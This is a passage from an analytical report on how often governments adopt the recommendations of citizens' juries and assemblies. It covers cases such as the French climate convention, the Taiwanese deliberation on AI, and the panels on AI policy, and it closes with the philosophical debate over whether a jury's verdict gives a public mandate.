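The Spanish figures are hard to apply to juries, mainly because the sample consisted of participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. In a participatory budget, residents decide how to spend money that the council has usually set aside already. The researchers estimated that proposals from these budgets had a 51 percent chance of full implementation, compared with 30 percent for the rest. The lower figure is a better starting point for juries, which rarely control any money. It may still be too high for national rules, because many of the Spanish proposals were modest, such as a walking trail from a castle.

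*Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the convention's recommendations and another 51 percent in modified form, leaving 29 percent unimplemented. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study and a network that specialises in climate assemblies published it, so neither had an obvious reason to make the result look bad.

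In the thesis *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making*, Pfeffer (2026) and several co-authors studied the influence of six climate assemblies: the national ones in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland and the United Kingdom, and one in Berlin. Of 490 recommendations (the thesis elsewhere gives 488), 67 percent were more ambitious than government policy and 27 percent were roughly the same. A government can report that it has implemented one of that 27 percent without changing anything.

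The researchers then used documents and experts' accounts to find out whether the recommendations had changed any decisions. Some had, by speeding up action or strengthening one side in a political dispute, but Pfeffer calls these cases exceptions.

| Source | What it covers | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 55 panels with data, out of nearly 300 | The OECD, from the information it could collect | More than half of recommendations carried out in 76% of panels, none in 11% |
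| Font and colleagues | 571 proposals from 39 Spanish processes | Researchers | 35% in full, about 31% in part, about 31% not at all |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | The French climate convention | Researchers | 20% in full, 51% modified |
| Pfeffer | About 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies | Researchers | Influence on decisions was the exception |

Institutions that assess themselves usually report better results. The European Parliament has reviewed the follow-up to the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of citizens' panels and debates that ended in 2022. It reported that nearly three quarters of the items it was tracking were complete after two years, with weaker results on democracy and education. Campaigners also choose which examples to highlight. The *2025 review* on a German website that promotes citizens' assemblies praises the Bavarian municipality of Kirchseeon,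 where almost all of a jury's 73 recommendations "are to be implemented". These measures were still only planned, and judging whether Kirchseeon is typical would require knowing how many other towns had shelved their reports.

### Cherry-picking

Suppose a jury on AI makes 20 proposals. Twelve are easy, such as publishing guidance or setting up a web page where people can report incidents. The other eight, such as creating a public testing body or licensing developers, would be expensive or meet strong resistance. If the government adopts only the 12 easy proposals, its adoption rate is 60 percent. The minister can truthfully say that the government accepted most of the report, even though it rejected all the difficult proposals.

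Counting adopted proposals gives each one equal weight, but jurors probably value some more than others. If they think each hard proposal would do five times as much good as an easy one, a government that adopts the 12 easy proposals and none of the eight hard ones has delivered 23 percent of the possible benefit (12 units out of 52). The adoption rate also depends on how the jurors divide up their proposals. If they had split each easy one in two, the same decisions would have produced a rate of 75 percent (24 out of 32). And if the ministry had already planned six of the 12 adopted proposals before the jury met, the jury could have influenced the adoption of at most six of the original 20.

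The Spanish councils were largely free to choose among proposals, and in 32 of the 39 processes they carried out some in full but not all. They were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, matched existing practice and had support inside the council. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if residents hadn't asked for them.

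Some refusals are justified, but before they disband, jurors can make cherry-picking easier to spot by naming the three proposals that matter most to them. The government would then have to report on those three separately, and couldn't hide their rejection by adopting a dozen others for web pages and leaflets.

### Ireland's vote on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly held its ballots on abortion in April 2017. A committee of both houses of parliament studied the results and in December recommended removing the constitutional restrictions and allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons up to 12 weeks. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters approved the constitutional change. Parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit later that year. Services began in January 2019, putting the assembly's central recommendation into practice less than two years after the ballots.

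The politicians didn't adopt everything. A large majority of the assembly had also wanted to allow abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that were not fatal, but the committee left this out and the law doesn't provide for it.

The assembly's influence is plausible but hard to measure. Many politicians already recognised that the law needed to change, as Pfeffer notes, but they feared a backlash from voters. The assembly let them share the responsibility, which probably brought the referendum forward. Its support for abortion without restriction as to reasons went further than many politicians had expected, so it may also have influenced the content of the new law.

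Advocates of citizens' assemblies who cite Ireland usually mean the assembly's report on abortion or an earlier convention's work on same-sex marriage. The assembly that considered abortion also recommended fixed-term parliaments, which Ireland still doesn't have.

### The French climate convention

The 150 members of the French convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Natura Sciences, an environmental news site, reported that his "without filter" promise covered the other 146, so by that measure he had accepted 98 percent of the proposals.

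A bill followed in 2021. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the chair of the parliamentary committee examining it told members of the convention that it came from their proposals. The law weakened some of those proposals, however. Members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. They had also wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. Members gave the government 2.7 out of 10 for its handling of that proposal. A source at the environment ministry replied that the government had been open about disagreeing with some measures, including the one on ecocide.

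The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) published a table on its website that graded each of its proposals. Members had asked for an effective ban, in all media, on advertising the products that emit the most greenhouse gases. According to the table, this proposal was "very partially implemented", although the law made it possible for the first time to ban the promotion of a product because of its carbon impact. The table also shows that one of the convention's measures on consumption was delayed from 2024, the date members had wanted, to five years after the end of trials.

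These totals can all be correct because they measure different things. Macron's 98 percent was a promise he made within days of receiving the report. Averchenkova and colleagues' 20 percent is the share the government had implemented as proposed by 2025, and their 71 percent also includes what it had implemented with changes. The "modified" column can include both small adjustments and severe cuts, such as replacing a four-hour limit with a two-and-a-half-hour one, which spares far more flights.

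The totals don't measure whether the convention met its target. According to CESE, the advisory council that organised the convention, that target was to cut emissions to at least 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. A government could adopt most of the convention's measures and still miss the target if it left out the ones that cut emissions most. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government had prioritised incentives over regulation. But they also found that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate, which suggests that the convention put some new ideas on the agenda.

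### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2016 a royal commission advised South Australia to pursue the lucrative business of storing other countries' spent nuclear fuel. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, asked a citizens' jury of more than 300 people, roughly ten times the usual size, under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the opportunity. That November, two thirds of the jurors answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, didn't trust the government to manage the project and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented.

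Weatherill still proposed a referendum, but only if the opposition would support the process. The opposition leader came out against the waste facility, and Weatherill abandoned the plan in June 2017.

The government therefore did what the jury had recommended, but only partly because of the jury. The opposition's refusal blocked the plan, though the jury's earlier verdict had made refusing easier. A recommendation against a project is also the easiest kind to carry out, since it needs no law, budget or staff, so counting it as equal to a recommendation to build something would be misleading.

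The case is better evidence that a jury can defy its commissioner. The words "if any" allowed jurors to reject the whole idea, and two-thirds of them did, after the government had spent heavily on exploring it. That majority fell short of the 80 percent usually required by the newDemocracy Foundation, which helped to run the jury. The result was still politically damaging, because the government needed public support to go ahead and the jury had shown that it could count on little.

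### The German parliament's assembly on food

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, decided in May 2023 to convene an assembly on food policy. The assembly began with 157 members, met between September 2023 and January 2024, and made nine recommendations. *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation* (Sack, Marx and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation commissioned by the Bundestag, examined what parliament did with them.

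Parliament took the report seriously at first. It debated the recommendations for 68 minutes at a prime time of day, and its food committee held four public hearings where assembly members could defend their proposals. Opposition and government parties tabled five motions that referred to the assembly. But the governing coalition collapsed, which brought the next election forward to February 2025. By then, parliament had not voted on any of the motions, the committee had not agreed on a decision, and none of the nine recommendations had become policy.

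Sack and colleagues caution that a year is very little time to turn a recommendation into a federal law. They also found few new ideas among the nine recommendations, because food policy was already a busy field and others had already proposed most of them. The Left had tabled similar motions on three of the subjects before the assembly voted. If parliament had passed one of those motions afterwards, it would have been hard to tell how much the assembly had contributed.

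The best-known recommendation, free school lunches, was also one of the most precise. *Empfehlungen an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2024), by the Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“, proposed starting with nurseries and adding the next age group every two years, so that all were covered within eight years. Such a timetable makes a law easier to draft, but the law would still need funding and a parliamentary majority.

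In September 2025 the new parliament referred the report to the food committee again. By then the Bundestag's president, Julia Klöckner, had dissolved the office that organised its assemblies. *‘A terrible signal’* (2025), published on the same campaign website as the praise for Kirchseeon, reports that she did so in the summer but that it became widely known only in late November. The new coalition had promised in its agreement to continue such assemblies. According to the civil rights group Humanistische Union, the office was closed because the coalition parties couldn't agree to hold another assembly and Klöckner wanted to avoid any impression that parliament was losing importance. The Bundestag could restore the office if it commissions another assembly.

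The October 2025 evaluation recommends that parliament make the office's work permanent because its staff had built up valuable experience, but their unit no longer existed by then.

### Conditions that favour adoption

The evidence is strongest for conditions that make a proposal convenient for the authority, and weaker for those a commissioner can create on purpose.

| Condition | Evidence | Type of evidence |
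|---|---|---|
| Support from the governing party and officials | Chance of full implementation 46% with their complete support, 17% without it | Statistical, Spain |
| Fit with existing policy | Chance of full implementation 42%, against 26% for proposals that challenge it | Statistical, Spain |
| Low cost | Chance of rejection about 20 points lower than for high-cost proposals | Statistical, Spain |
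| Money from outside | Chance of rejection 15 points lower | Statistical, Spain |
| A precise text | The French government responded better to detailed proposals, but German school lunches stalled | One study of a single assembly, and a counterexample |
| A commissioner with the power to act | Influence came mainly where leaders delegated authority and supported the assembly | Comparison of six assemblies |
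| A referendum or parliamentary vote to follow | Ireland held one, while the German motions never reached a vote | Cases |
| Cross-party sponsors | South Australia's plan failed without them | Cases |
| A set date for the reply | None of these studies isolates its effect | Argument only |

The Spanish figures are associations. The largest, for officials' support, needs particular care because the researchers collected that information in 2014, when people already knew which proposals had succeeded. An official may remember supporting a path because the council built it. The association with cost is less open to this objection, though cheap proposals may differ from expensive ones in other ways.

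In Spain, proposals from well-organised processes were also less likely to be rejected. The rejection rate was almost 20 percentage points lower for processes with facilitators, good information and outside consultants than for those with none of these. Better discussion may produce better proposals, but a council that pays for all three may have been more willing to act from the beginning. The town's wealth, size and experience of participation made no clear difference, nor did the number of proposals.

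Some of these conditions make adoption more likely but reduce a jury's influence. A jury could raise its adoption rate by finding out what the ministry already wants and recommending that. Its recommendations would be cheap to carry out, popular with officials and consistent with existing policy, but the government might have done nearly all of what it proposed anyway. This problem is especially serious for a jury on frontier AI, because many of its proposals are likely to be new duties on companies. In France, the government was less inclined to favour proposals for regulation.

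A commissioner who wants a jury to have influence should therefore focus on conditions that don't reward timid proposals. A guaranteed vote in parliament forces politicians to take a position on the expensive recommendations as well as the easy ones. A deadline for the government's reply can at least make delay visible. Both are more likely to survive an election if the government and the main opposition party agree to them before the jury meets.

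Parliaments also need enough time to act on an assembly's recommendations. The Bundestag received its assembly's report about nine months after deciding to commission it, and then had only a year until the election. Sack and colleagues advise parliaments to commission an assembly in the first year of a term. If the work again took nine months, a parliament with a four-year term would have more than two years left to pass a law, provided the government lasts.

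## What governments did with the recommendations of AI juries

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon online discussing what large platforms should do about AI-generated falsehoods. Within four months, the legislature passed laws on electronic signatures and fraud. Audrey Tang, who convened the event as minister of digital affairs, treats the new advertising rules as its direct result. According to Tang, more than 85 percent of the participants were happy with a bundle of policies, the rest could live with it, and "it became law". The ministry's own results and the history of the two bills support only a weaker version of this claim, though no other panel on AI has as strong a claim to have produced national legislation.

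### The Taiwanese panel and its answers

The event was a deliberative poll, so participants wrote no joint text. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, fewer than one for every 100 messages. They selected participants to match the population by age, sex and region, and put them in 44 groups of about ten.

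The panel didn't match the wider population in education or work, although Tang calls it "statistically the same as the wider polity". About 88 percent of participants had at least a college degree. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, while the organisers had aimed for about 54 percent. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people in digital occupations, and the organisers planned to recruit about 50 of them through companies and social networks instead of by lottery.

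Participants rated policy options that the organisers had written in advance. The ministry published results for 17 of them, including these:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
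| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should require users to label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals after deliberation, usually by only a few points. Large majorities still backed nearly all the proposals, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that strict rules for platforms would be popular. But the deliberation didn't create that demand, since support for fines was higher beforehand. The answers also don't show whether participants preferred self-regulation or government supervision, because at least 71 percent must have agreed both that platforms should have primary responsibility and that the government should.

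None of the 17 proposals deals with who pays for an advertisement, whether advertisers must sign it, or who compensates the people it deceives. Yet Tang says the participants' main demands were about these issues. According to Tang, they wanted advertisers to prove their identity and sign their ads digitally, platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned ads, and the government to slow down traffic to any foreign platform that refused to accept liability.

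Participants may have raised these ideas in the small groups. Tang mentioned signatures and more oversight of paid messages in a conversation four days after the event, according to a transcript on SayIt (2024). But the ministry's published results don't show how many participants wanted these measures, and its figures of around 85 percent are for other proposals.

### Two bills that were already under way

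The panel had little or no influence on the electronic signature law. The ministry had published draft amendments on 27 June 2023, according to DIGITIMES, and the Cabinet approved the bill on 29 February 2024, more than three weeks before the deliberation. Focus Taiwan (2024) reported that the bill gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as signatures on paper and made it easier to recognise foreign ones. Those provisions concern documents in general, not advertisements. The legislature passed the amendments on 30 April, as Tseng, Chen and Huang record in *The Electronic Signatures Act Amended*.

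The idea of signed advertisements also predates the panel. On the day the Cabinet approved the bill, Tang said the ministry would encourage procedures for checking digital signatures before an account could publish investment ads on Meta, Google or Line. Participants asked for signatures three weeks later.

The case that the panel influenced the anti-fraud law is stronger. On 21 March, two days before the deliberation, the Interior Ministry said that a bill on fraud committed with generative AI would reach the legislature by the end of April (Taipei Times, 2024). The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the legislature passed the law on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024). That was almost four months after the deliberation, though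 Tang says two. If the package included the bill that the Interior Ministry had announced, officials had decided to legislate before the panel met, but they still had almost seven weeks between the deliberation and the Cabinet's approval to change the text.

Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide to the Act, makes it possible to compare its clauses with the demands that Tang describes:

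| Demand, by Tang's account | What the Act requires | What existed before the panel met |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers prove their identity and sign their ads | Platforms must verify advertisers and whoever funds the ads, and a digital signature is one of several permitted methods | Tang's plan for signature checks on investment ads |
| Platforms pay for losses from unsigned ads | Platforms may be jointly liable if they fail in their duties to deal with suspected scams | Fines for failing to remove reported investment scams, but no known duty to compensate victims |
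| Foreign platforms open an office in Taiwan | Foreign platforms without a local presence must name a legal representative | Not established |
| The government slows traffic to platforms that refuse liability | The government may restrict traffic after serious or persistent violations | Not established |

The fines in the second row date from 2023, when platforms had to remove suspected fraudulent investment ads within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation (Taipei Times, 2023). The new Act kept the 24-hour limit and extended it to other suspected scam ads. Its liability clause is narrower than Tang's version of the demand, because a platform that removes a suspected scam in time and meets its other duties doesn't have to compensate victims merely because the ad was unsigned.

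The Act also matches one of the proposals that participants certainly voted on. Nearly 90 percent wanted labels on AI-generated content, and the Act requires a label on advertisements that show a person's likeness made with AI. The ministry described this clause as "in line with public expectations", which does not establish that the idea came from the participants. Participants also wanted the government to suspend AI systems that violate the standards, but the Act's rules for advertising platforms do not give it that power.

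A researcher could resolve much of the uncertainty by comparing the Interior Ministry's March draft with the Cabinet's text of 9 May. If the liability clause or the traffic restrictions appeared only in the later version, that would be reasonable evidence that the panel had some influence. The change could still have other explanations, since Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also consulted the platforms several times while drafting the Act. Two other accounts of the deliberation contain no claims about legislation. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* only describes the event. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, an entry in a public database of participation projects, lists changes in knowledge and attitudes but none in law.

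### Enforcement in Taiwan

The advertiser checks have reached step five because they are in force, whether or not the panel deserves credit for them. Platforms have had to verify and disclose advertisers since 1 January 2025. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta TWD 1 million, or about US$34,000, over two Facebook advertisements that didn't disclose who had placed and funded them. That sum is trivial for Meta, but the ministry fines companies for each advertisement, so 1,000 advertisements would cost about US$17 million at the same rate.

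Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent during 2025. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, an American government institute for security studies, reports that financial losses from online scams fell by 50 percent in the first year of a wider anti-fraud initiative. That initiative included AI tools that detect suspicious bank accounts and a website where the public could report scam ads. Neither figure isolates the effect of the advertising rules, let alone that of the panel.

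The ministry's announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, listed a meeting on AI evaluation as the next step after the deliberation. On 17 April, large international companies discussed the participants' views and were positive about submitting language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. This connected the panel's work more closely to frontier AI than the advertising rules did, but the companies' willingness to cooperate does not mean that the government adopted the panel's recommendations.

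### How the British regulator used its juries

It is easier to trace what the Information Commissioner's Office did with its two juries of 2019. The regulator was going to publish guidance on explaining AI decisions anyway, because a government-commissioned review of the AI industry had proposed it in 2017 and ministers had agreed, but it had not settled the content. In June 2019 it published the juries' results and their implications for the guidance, and that December it consulted on a draft. It issued the final text, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in May 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

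The jurors' main message was that the need for an explanation depends on the situation. The guidance reflects this by listing five factors for organisations to consider: their field, the decision's impact on the person, the data, the urgency, and the audience. A hospital and a recruiter can therefore emphasise different information, which fits how the jurors voted.

The regulator only partly followed the jurors' votes. For matching kidneys, nearly all the jurors chose accuracy over any explanation, but the guidance advises organisations to use opaque systems only after they have considered the risks and can add tools that help explain the results. The organisers had let jurors vote for an option that the regulator couldn't always recommend, because European data protection law, which Britain had kept, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that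 a computer makes without a human.

Official guidance counts as step four. This guidance isn't a statutory code, so organisations can depart from it if they comply with data protection law in another way. A higher grade isn't justified without evidence of how many organisations follow the guidance.

The juries probably had some influence on the regulator's guidance. The regulator had also consulted people from industry, and specialists already knew that a doctor and a patient need different explanations, so it would probably have mentioned context even without the juries. But the juries gave it evidence, early enough to use, of how far people's priorities differ between health care and criminal justice. The regulator was writing the guidance itself, so it didn't need a minister or parliament to act.

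### The Belgian panel and the European Union's agenda

A government commissioned Belgium's AI panel but had very little time to act on its recommendations. The members finished on 21 April 2024, Belgium held a national election on 9 June, and its presidency of the Council of the European Union ended on 30 June. The organisers had hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which the heads of government adopted on 27 June.

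That agenda lists AI among the technologies in which Europe should strengthen its own capacities. This matches the members' request for more investment in European AI, but governments had been calling for such investment for years, and the agenda doesn't mention the panel. The agenda also sets political priorities without imposing duties on anyone, so even a recommendation clearly borrowed from the panel would have reached only step three.

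The EU's AI Act is a better test because the members made specific proposals about it. They wanted it to treat deepfakes as high risk, but the Act mainly requires people to disclose them. They also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break European rules. Negotiators had put such a power into the Act before the panel met, so it would be wrong to count this as a recommendation that became law.

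The Belgian government received and publicised the panel's report, but no EU institution appears to have answered its nine messages one by one.

### Panels that no government commissioned

Connected by Data's People's Panel of 2023 had about a dozen members, and no government had promised to respond to its recommendations. The best-known of these was to create a global body to govern AI. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, but these grew out of the work of experts the secretary-general had appointed before the People's Panel reported. Neither can make binding rules, so the People's Panel's recommendation has not been carried out.

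The Irish jury on AI in health care, which the patient organisation IPPOSI convened, published its report in 2025. A minister could act on its proposals more easily, since a national parliament can create the licensing regulator that the jurors asked for, but the government doesn't appear to have published a reply. If Ireland strengthens supervision, it will be hard to tell whether the jury contributed, because the EU's AI Act obliges every member state to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems, including those in medical devices.

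University researchers convened 30 Australians to consider AI in diagnosis and screening. The jury recommended a national charter for AI in health care, but no such charter appears to exist. The researchers published the recommendations in a medical journal, where officials can read them but no one is obliged to respond.

There is no sign so far that the Swiss government has adopted any proposal because of the EPFL AI Center's assembly, but the assembly may still influence Swiss law. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. When the draft opens for public comment, the assembly's 40 members and organisers could compare its clauses with their own proposals. The proposal for a new federal AI office would be the easiest to trace to the assembly, because few others are likely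 to have asked for it in the same form.

### Ireland's call for a citizens' assembly

The Irish parliament's committee on artificial intelligence has called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its interim reports. The government doesn't appear to have agreed to hold one. Its agreement is nearly essential, because parliament sets up Irish assemblies by resolution, which a government majority can block, and the assemblies depend on public funds.

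Ireland would be a promising place to try a citizens' assembly on AI. It has experience taking an assembly's report through a parliamentary committee and then into legislation, and several of the largest AI companies have offices in Dublin. But an assembly couldn't rewrite the duties of companies that develop frontier models, because the AI Act sets these for the whole EU and the European Commission enforces them. It could recommend how Ireland's public services should use AI, or what position its ministers should take when the EU revises the Act. Ireland had more influence than usual over the EU's agenda when it held the Council presidency in the second half of 2026, but an assembly would have had to start at least a year earlier to use that influence.

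### Other panels

A European panel of about 150 people on democratic resilience finished in November 2026. It made 23 recommendations, and it is too early to grade them. The European Commission published a plan within about three months of its virtual worlds panel. A similar plan for the new panel would show how far the Commission agrees with the recommendations, but wouldn't by itself move any of them to step four.

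In Germany, the Bertelsmann Foundation and the federal interior ministry held an assembly of about 120 people on disinformation, including AI-generated fakes. The interior minister received the assembly's report in September 2024, and the governing coalition collapsed that November. In France, the city of Montpellier asked some 40 residents how it should use AI. A city can apply such advice to its own software without waiting for parliament, but no one has published a comparison of the residents' proposals with the city's later decisions.

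In 2023 the Center for New Democratic Processes, formerly Crosby's Jefferson Center, ran an online assembly on high-risk AI with about 40 Americans. No federal agency had promised to act on the assembly's recommendations, and none of them appears to have led to a federal rule.

For each panel, the table gives the highest step that any of its recommendations had reached by the end of November 2026. For panels without a government commissioner, step one means only that the sponsor has the report.

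| Panel | Commissioner | Size | Subject | Highest step | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | Ministry | 447 | AI and information integrity | 5 for advertiser checks, if participants asked for them; 4 for labels on AI-generated likenesses in ads | Weak, because officials had already announced a bill |
| Britain, 2019 | Regulator and research centre | 36, in two juries | Explaining AI decisions | 4 | Moderate, because the regulator used the results while drafting |
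| Belgium, 2024 | Government | 60 | AI in Europe | 1 | None found |
| Germany, 2024 | Foundation and ministry | About 120 | Disinformation, including AI fakes | 1 | None found |
| Britain, 2023 | Non-profit | About 12 | AI in general | 1 | None found |
| United States, 2023 | Non-profit | About 40 | High-risk AI | 1 | None found |
| Australia, 2023 | Researchers | 30 | AI in diagnosis and screening | 1 | None found |
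| Ireland, 2024 | Patient organisation | 24 | AI in health care | 1 | None found |
| Switzerland, 2025 | University centre | 40 | AI and society | 1 | None found |
| European Union, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | Democratic resilience | Too recent | Too recent |

These grades could rise, because officials may use a report without citing it and laws can take years to pass. They also can't be turned into a success rate, because five of the ten panels had no government backing and the list is more likely to include panels that publicised their work well.

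### Rules on frontier model safety

No jury's recommendation on the safety of frontier models appears to have become a binding rule anywhere. Taiwan's advertising law doesn't count because it regulates what people do with AI-generated images, while a frontier safety rule would place duties on the model's developer. Under the Taiwanese law, an advertiser has to label a fake image of a celebrity however capable the model that made it.

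Negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts then consulted nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals and wrote the code of practice that explains how to comply. California's frontier AI law of 2025 drew on a report by academics and policy experts whom the governor had asked for advice, and Illinois later modelled its law on the bills in California and New York. Citizens chosen by lottery had no formal part in any of these processes.

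Governments have hardly ever asked a jury about frontier safety. The British, Irish and Australian juries considered particular uses of AI, and the Belgian and Swiss panels only touched on human control over it. The Taiwanese participants came closest when they supported suspending AI systems that violate standards for the accuracy and integrity of information, but those standards did not cover catastrophic harm. The absence of a binding rule therefore reflects the remits that governments have chosen more than how they would treat a jury's advice on frontier safety.

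### Ordinary public comments

Open consultations, the usual way of asking the public about AI, have not clearly been more effective than these juries. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines one consultation in each of three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The researchers judged that all three governments had informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged the comments, but that none had been "responsive".

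Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap was the weakest. The ministry opened it on 29 January 2024, closed it on 6 February and published the final roadmap six days later. More than half of the 73 respondents were academics. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant contributions. But the final document kept the draft's structure and content and didn't list any changes.

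The American consultation is closer to frontier safety, because it asked whether the government should restrict powerful models that anyone can download in the form of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Individuals sent 74 percent of the comments, and the anonymous comments strongly favoured open models. In July 2024 the responsible agency advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict such models immediately. Commenters who favoured openness got much of what they wanted, but the agency's report didn't show how their comments had affected its advice.

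Australia did more to show its reasoning. Its government held roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people, published an interim response in January 2024, and linked specific submissions to its plans. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI "guardrails", meaning mandatory precautions for risky systems, and explained how public comments had contributed to that decision. Aaronson and Moreno's verdict seems harsh here, because the group did meet and the government gave its reasons. However, Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 did not go ahead with the guardrails.

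Three consultations and ten very different panels are too few to show whether governments heed consultations or juries more. The two methods differ most clearly in who takes part. People have to hear about an open consultation and have a reason to respond, which favours companies and specialists, whereas a jury's organisers can pay for the time of people who would never have responded. But open consultations let specialists point out errors in particular clauses. A government could use both methods by asking a jury what a rule should achieve and then publishing the draft for comment. If the final text departs from the jury's recommendation, officials should say whose comment persuaded them, so that the jurors can see whether the change corrected a technical error or met a company's objection to the rule itself.

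## Whether a jury's verdict gives a public mandate

A government can gain from a jury even if it would have passed the same law without one. If people accept a costly rule more readily because a randomly selected panel backed it, a minister can better resist companies that want to weaken the rule. This acceptance is the political cover that a mandate is supposed to provide. A mandate is also supposed to give the government a good reason to act in the public's name, and a government can have the cover without that reason. Philosophers have argued about the reason, while survey experiments have measured something close to political cover.

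### From a panel's vote to public authority

The usual argument for a mandate has four steps:

1. The jury resembles the public.
2. Its members have heard the evidence and thought the matter through.
3. Their verdict is therefore what the public would think if it were informed.
4. A government that follows the verdict therefore acts with the public's authority.

A jury resembles the public only approximately, because small panels have large margins of error and most people who are invited decline. How well jurors think a question through depends on their briefing, which can be slanted. Organisers can reduce both problems with money and care. The flaws in the two inferences that follow are harder to fix.

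James Fishkin defends treating a jury's verdict as evidence of what an informed public would think, and argues that conclusions people would reach under good conditions for deliberation should count as recommendations. But two panels that hear the same evidence can reach different conclusions. The two British juries on explaining AI decisions largely agreed about the stroke and kidney cases but not about recruitment, so one jury's verdict was a less reliable guide to informed opinion on hiring than on medicine.

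Even if a jury's verdict matched exactly what an informed public would think, the public would not have authorised it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in the 1970s about John Rawls's theory of justice, which relies on an agreement that people would make under fair conditions. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Similarly, a surgeon has to explain an operation to a conscious patient and ask for his consent, even if he would agree once he understood it.

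Defenders of juries can reply that governments write thousands of technical rules without asking anyone. When the public has no view on a rule, such as how many days a developer has to report an incident, a jury's verdict can serve as a best guess about what the public would want. A minister has good reason to prefer that guess to her own preference, as a surgeon does with an unconscious patient. But the verdict doesn't give her the authority that a vote does.

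Hélène Landemore defends random selection without having to guess what the public would think. In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, she argues that a lottery is a democratic way to fill an office because it gives everyone the same chance of holding it, whereas elections favour people who are confident, well connected or rich. She accepts that equal access isn't enough to make a body legitimate and that citizens also have to authorise it, for instance by voting to create it, which no electorate has done for a panel on AI.

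### Lafont on blind deference

Cristina Lafont objects that a jury with real power would require everyone else to defer blindly to its members. Petit and Oleart quote her conclusion: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many."

This worry applies even if the panel perfectly represents the public. Suppose 24 jurors start out evenly divided on whether frontier developers should need a licence. After four days, four opponents have changed their minds and no supporters have, so the jury backs licensing by 16 votes to 8. Eight of the 12 jurors who started out opposed still are, so the best guess is that a citizen who opposes licensing would still oppose it after hearing all the evidence. She learns from the verdict what most jurors concluded, but it gives her no reason to think that they decided as she would have.

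One reply is that majority rule requires the losers only to accept the result, not to agree with it. But the losers in an election or a referendum could vote and try to persuade other voters. The citizen in the example could do neither. Landemore would say that this citizen had an equal chance of a seat, although for the Belgian AI panel that chance was only about one in 190,000 (60 seats for more than 11 million residents).

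Another reply is that people already defer to judges, doctors and members of parliament without checking their reasoning. Lafont answers that citizens keep some control over their representatives, since they can judge a party by its programme and vote it out, but have no such control over jurors.

### Parties, unions and jurors nobody can vote out

A lottery also bypasses the organisations through which people usually press their interests. Petit and Oleart argue that panels promote an almost mythical "everyday citizen" while sidelining political parties, trade unions and civil society. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* goes further and argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from the authorities, and that panels that serve the authorities can sideline or undermine those demands.

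The criticism matters in practice for AI, because a jury that recommends incident reporting disbands after a few weekends, while a union or campaign group can still complain if a company stops reporting two years later. But companies are organised too, and usually have more money than their critics, so a process that relied only on organised groups could favour developers. Unions and campaigners can press for a jury's recommendations after it disbands, which keeps the independence of random selection without making jurors the only people who speak for the public.

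Voters can't remove jurors, which is partly an advantage, because a juror can recommend higher charges for AI services without worrying about re-election. The danger is that a minister will use her recommendation to avoid responsibility. If a licensing rule drives a useful product out of the country and the minister says that the jury decided, voters can't punish the jury, and the minister has disowned the decision. A minister who adopts a jury's proposal should therefore defend it in parliament on its merits, as if officials had written it.

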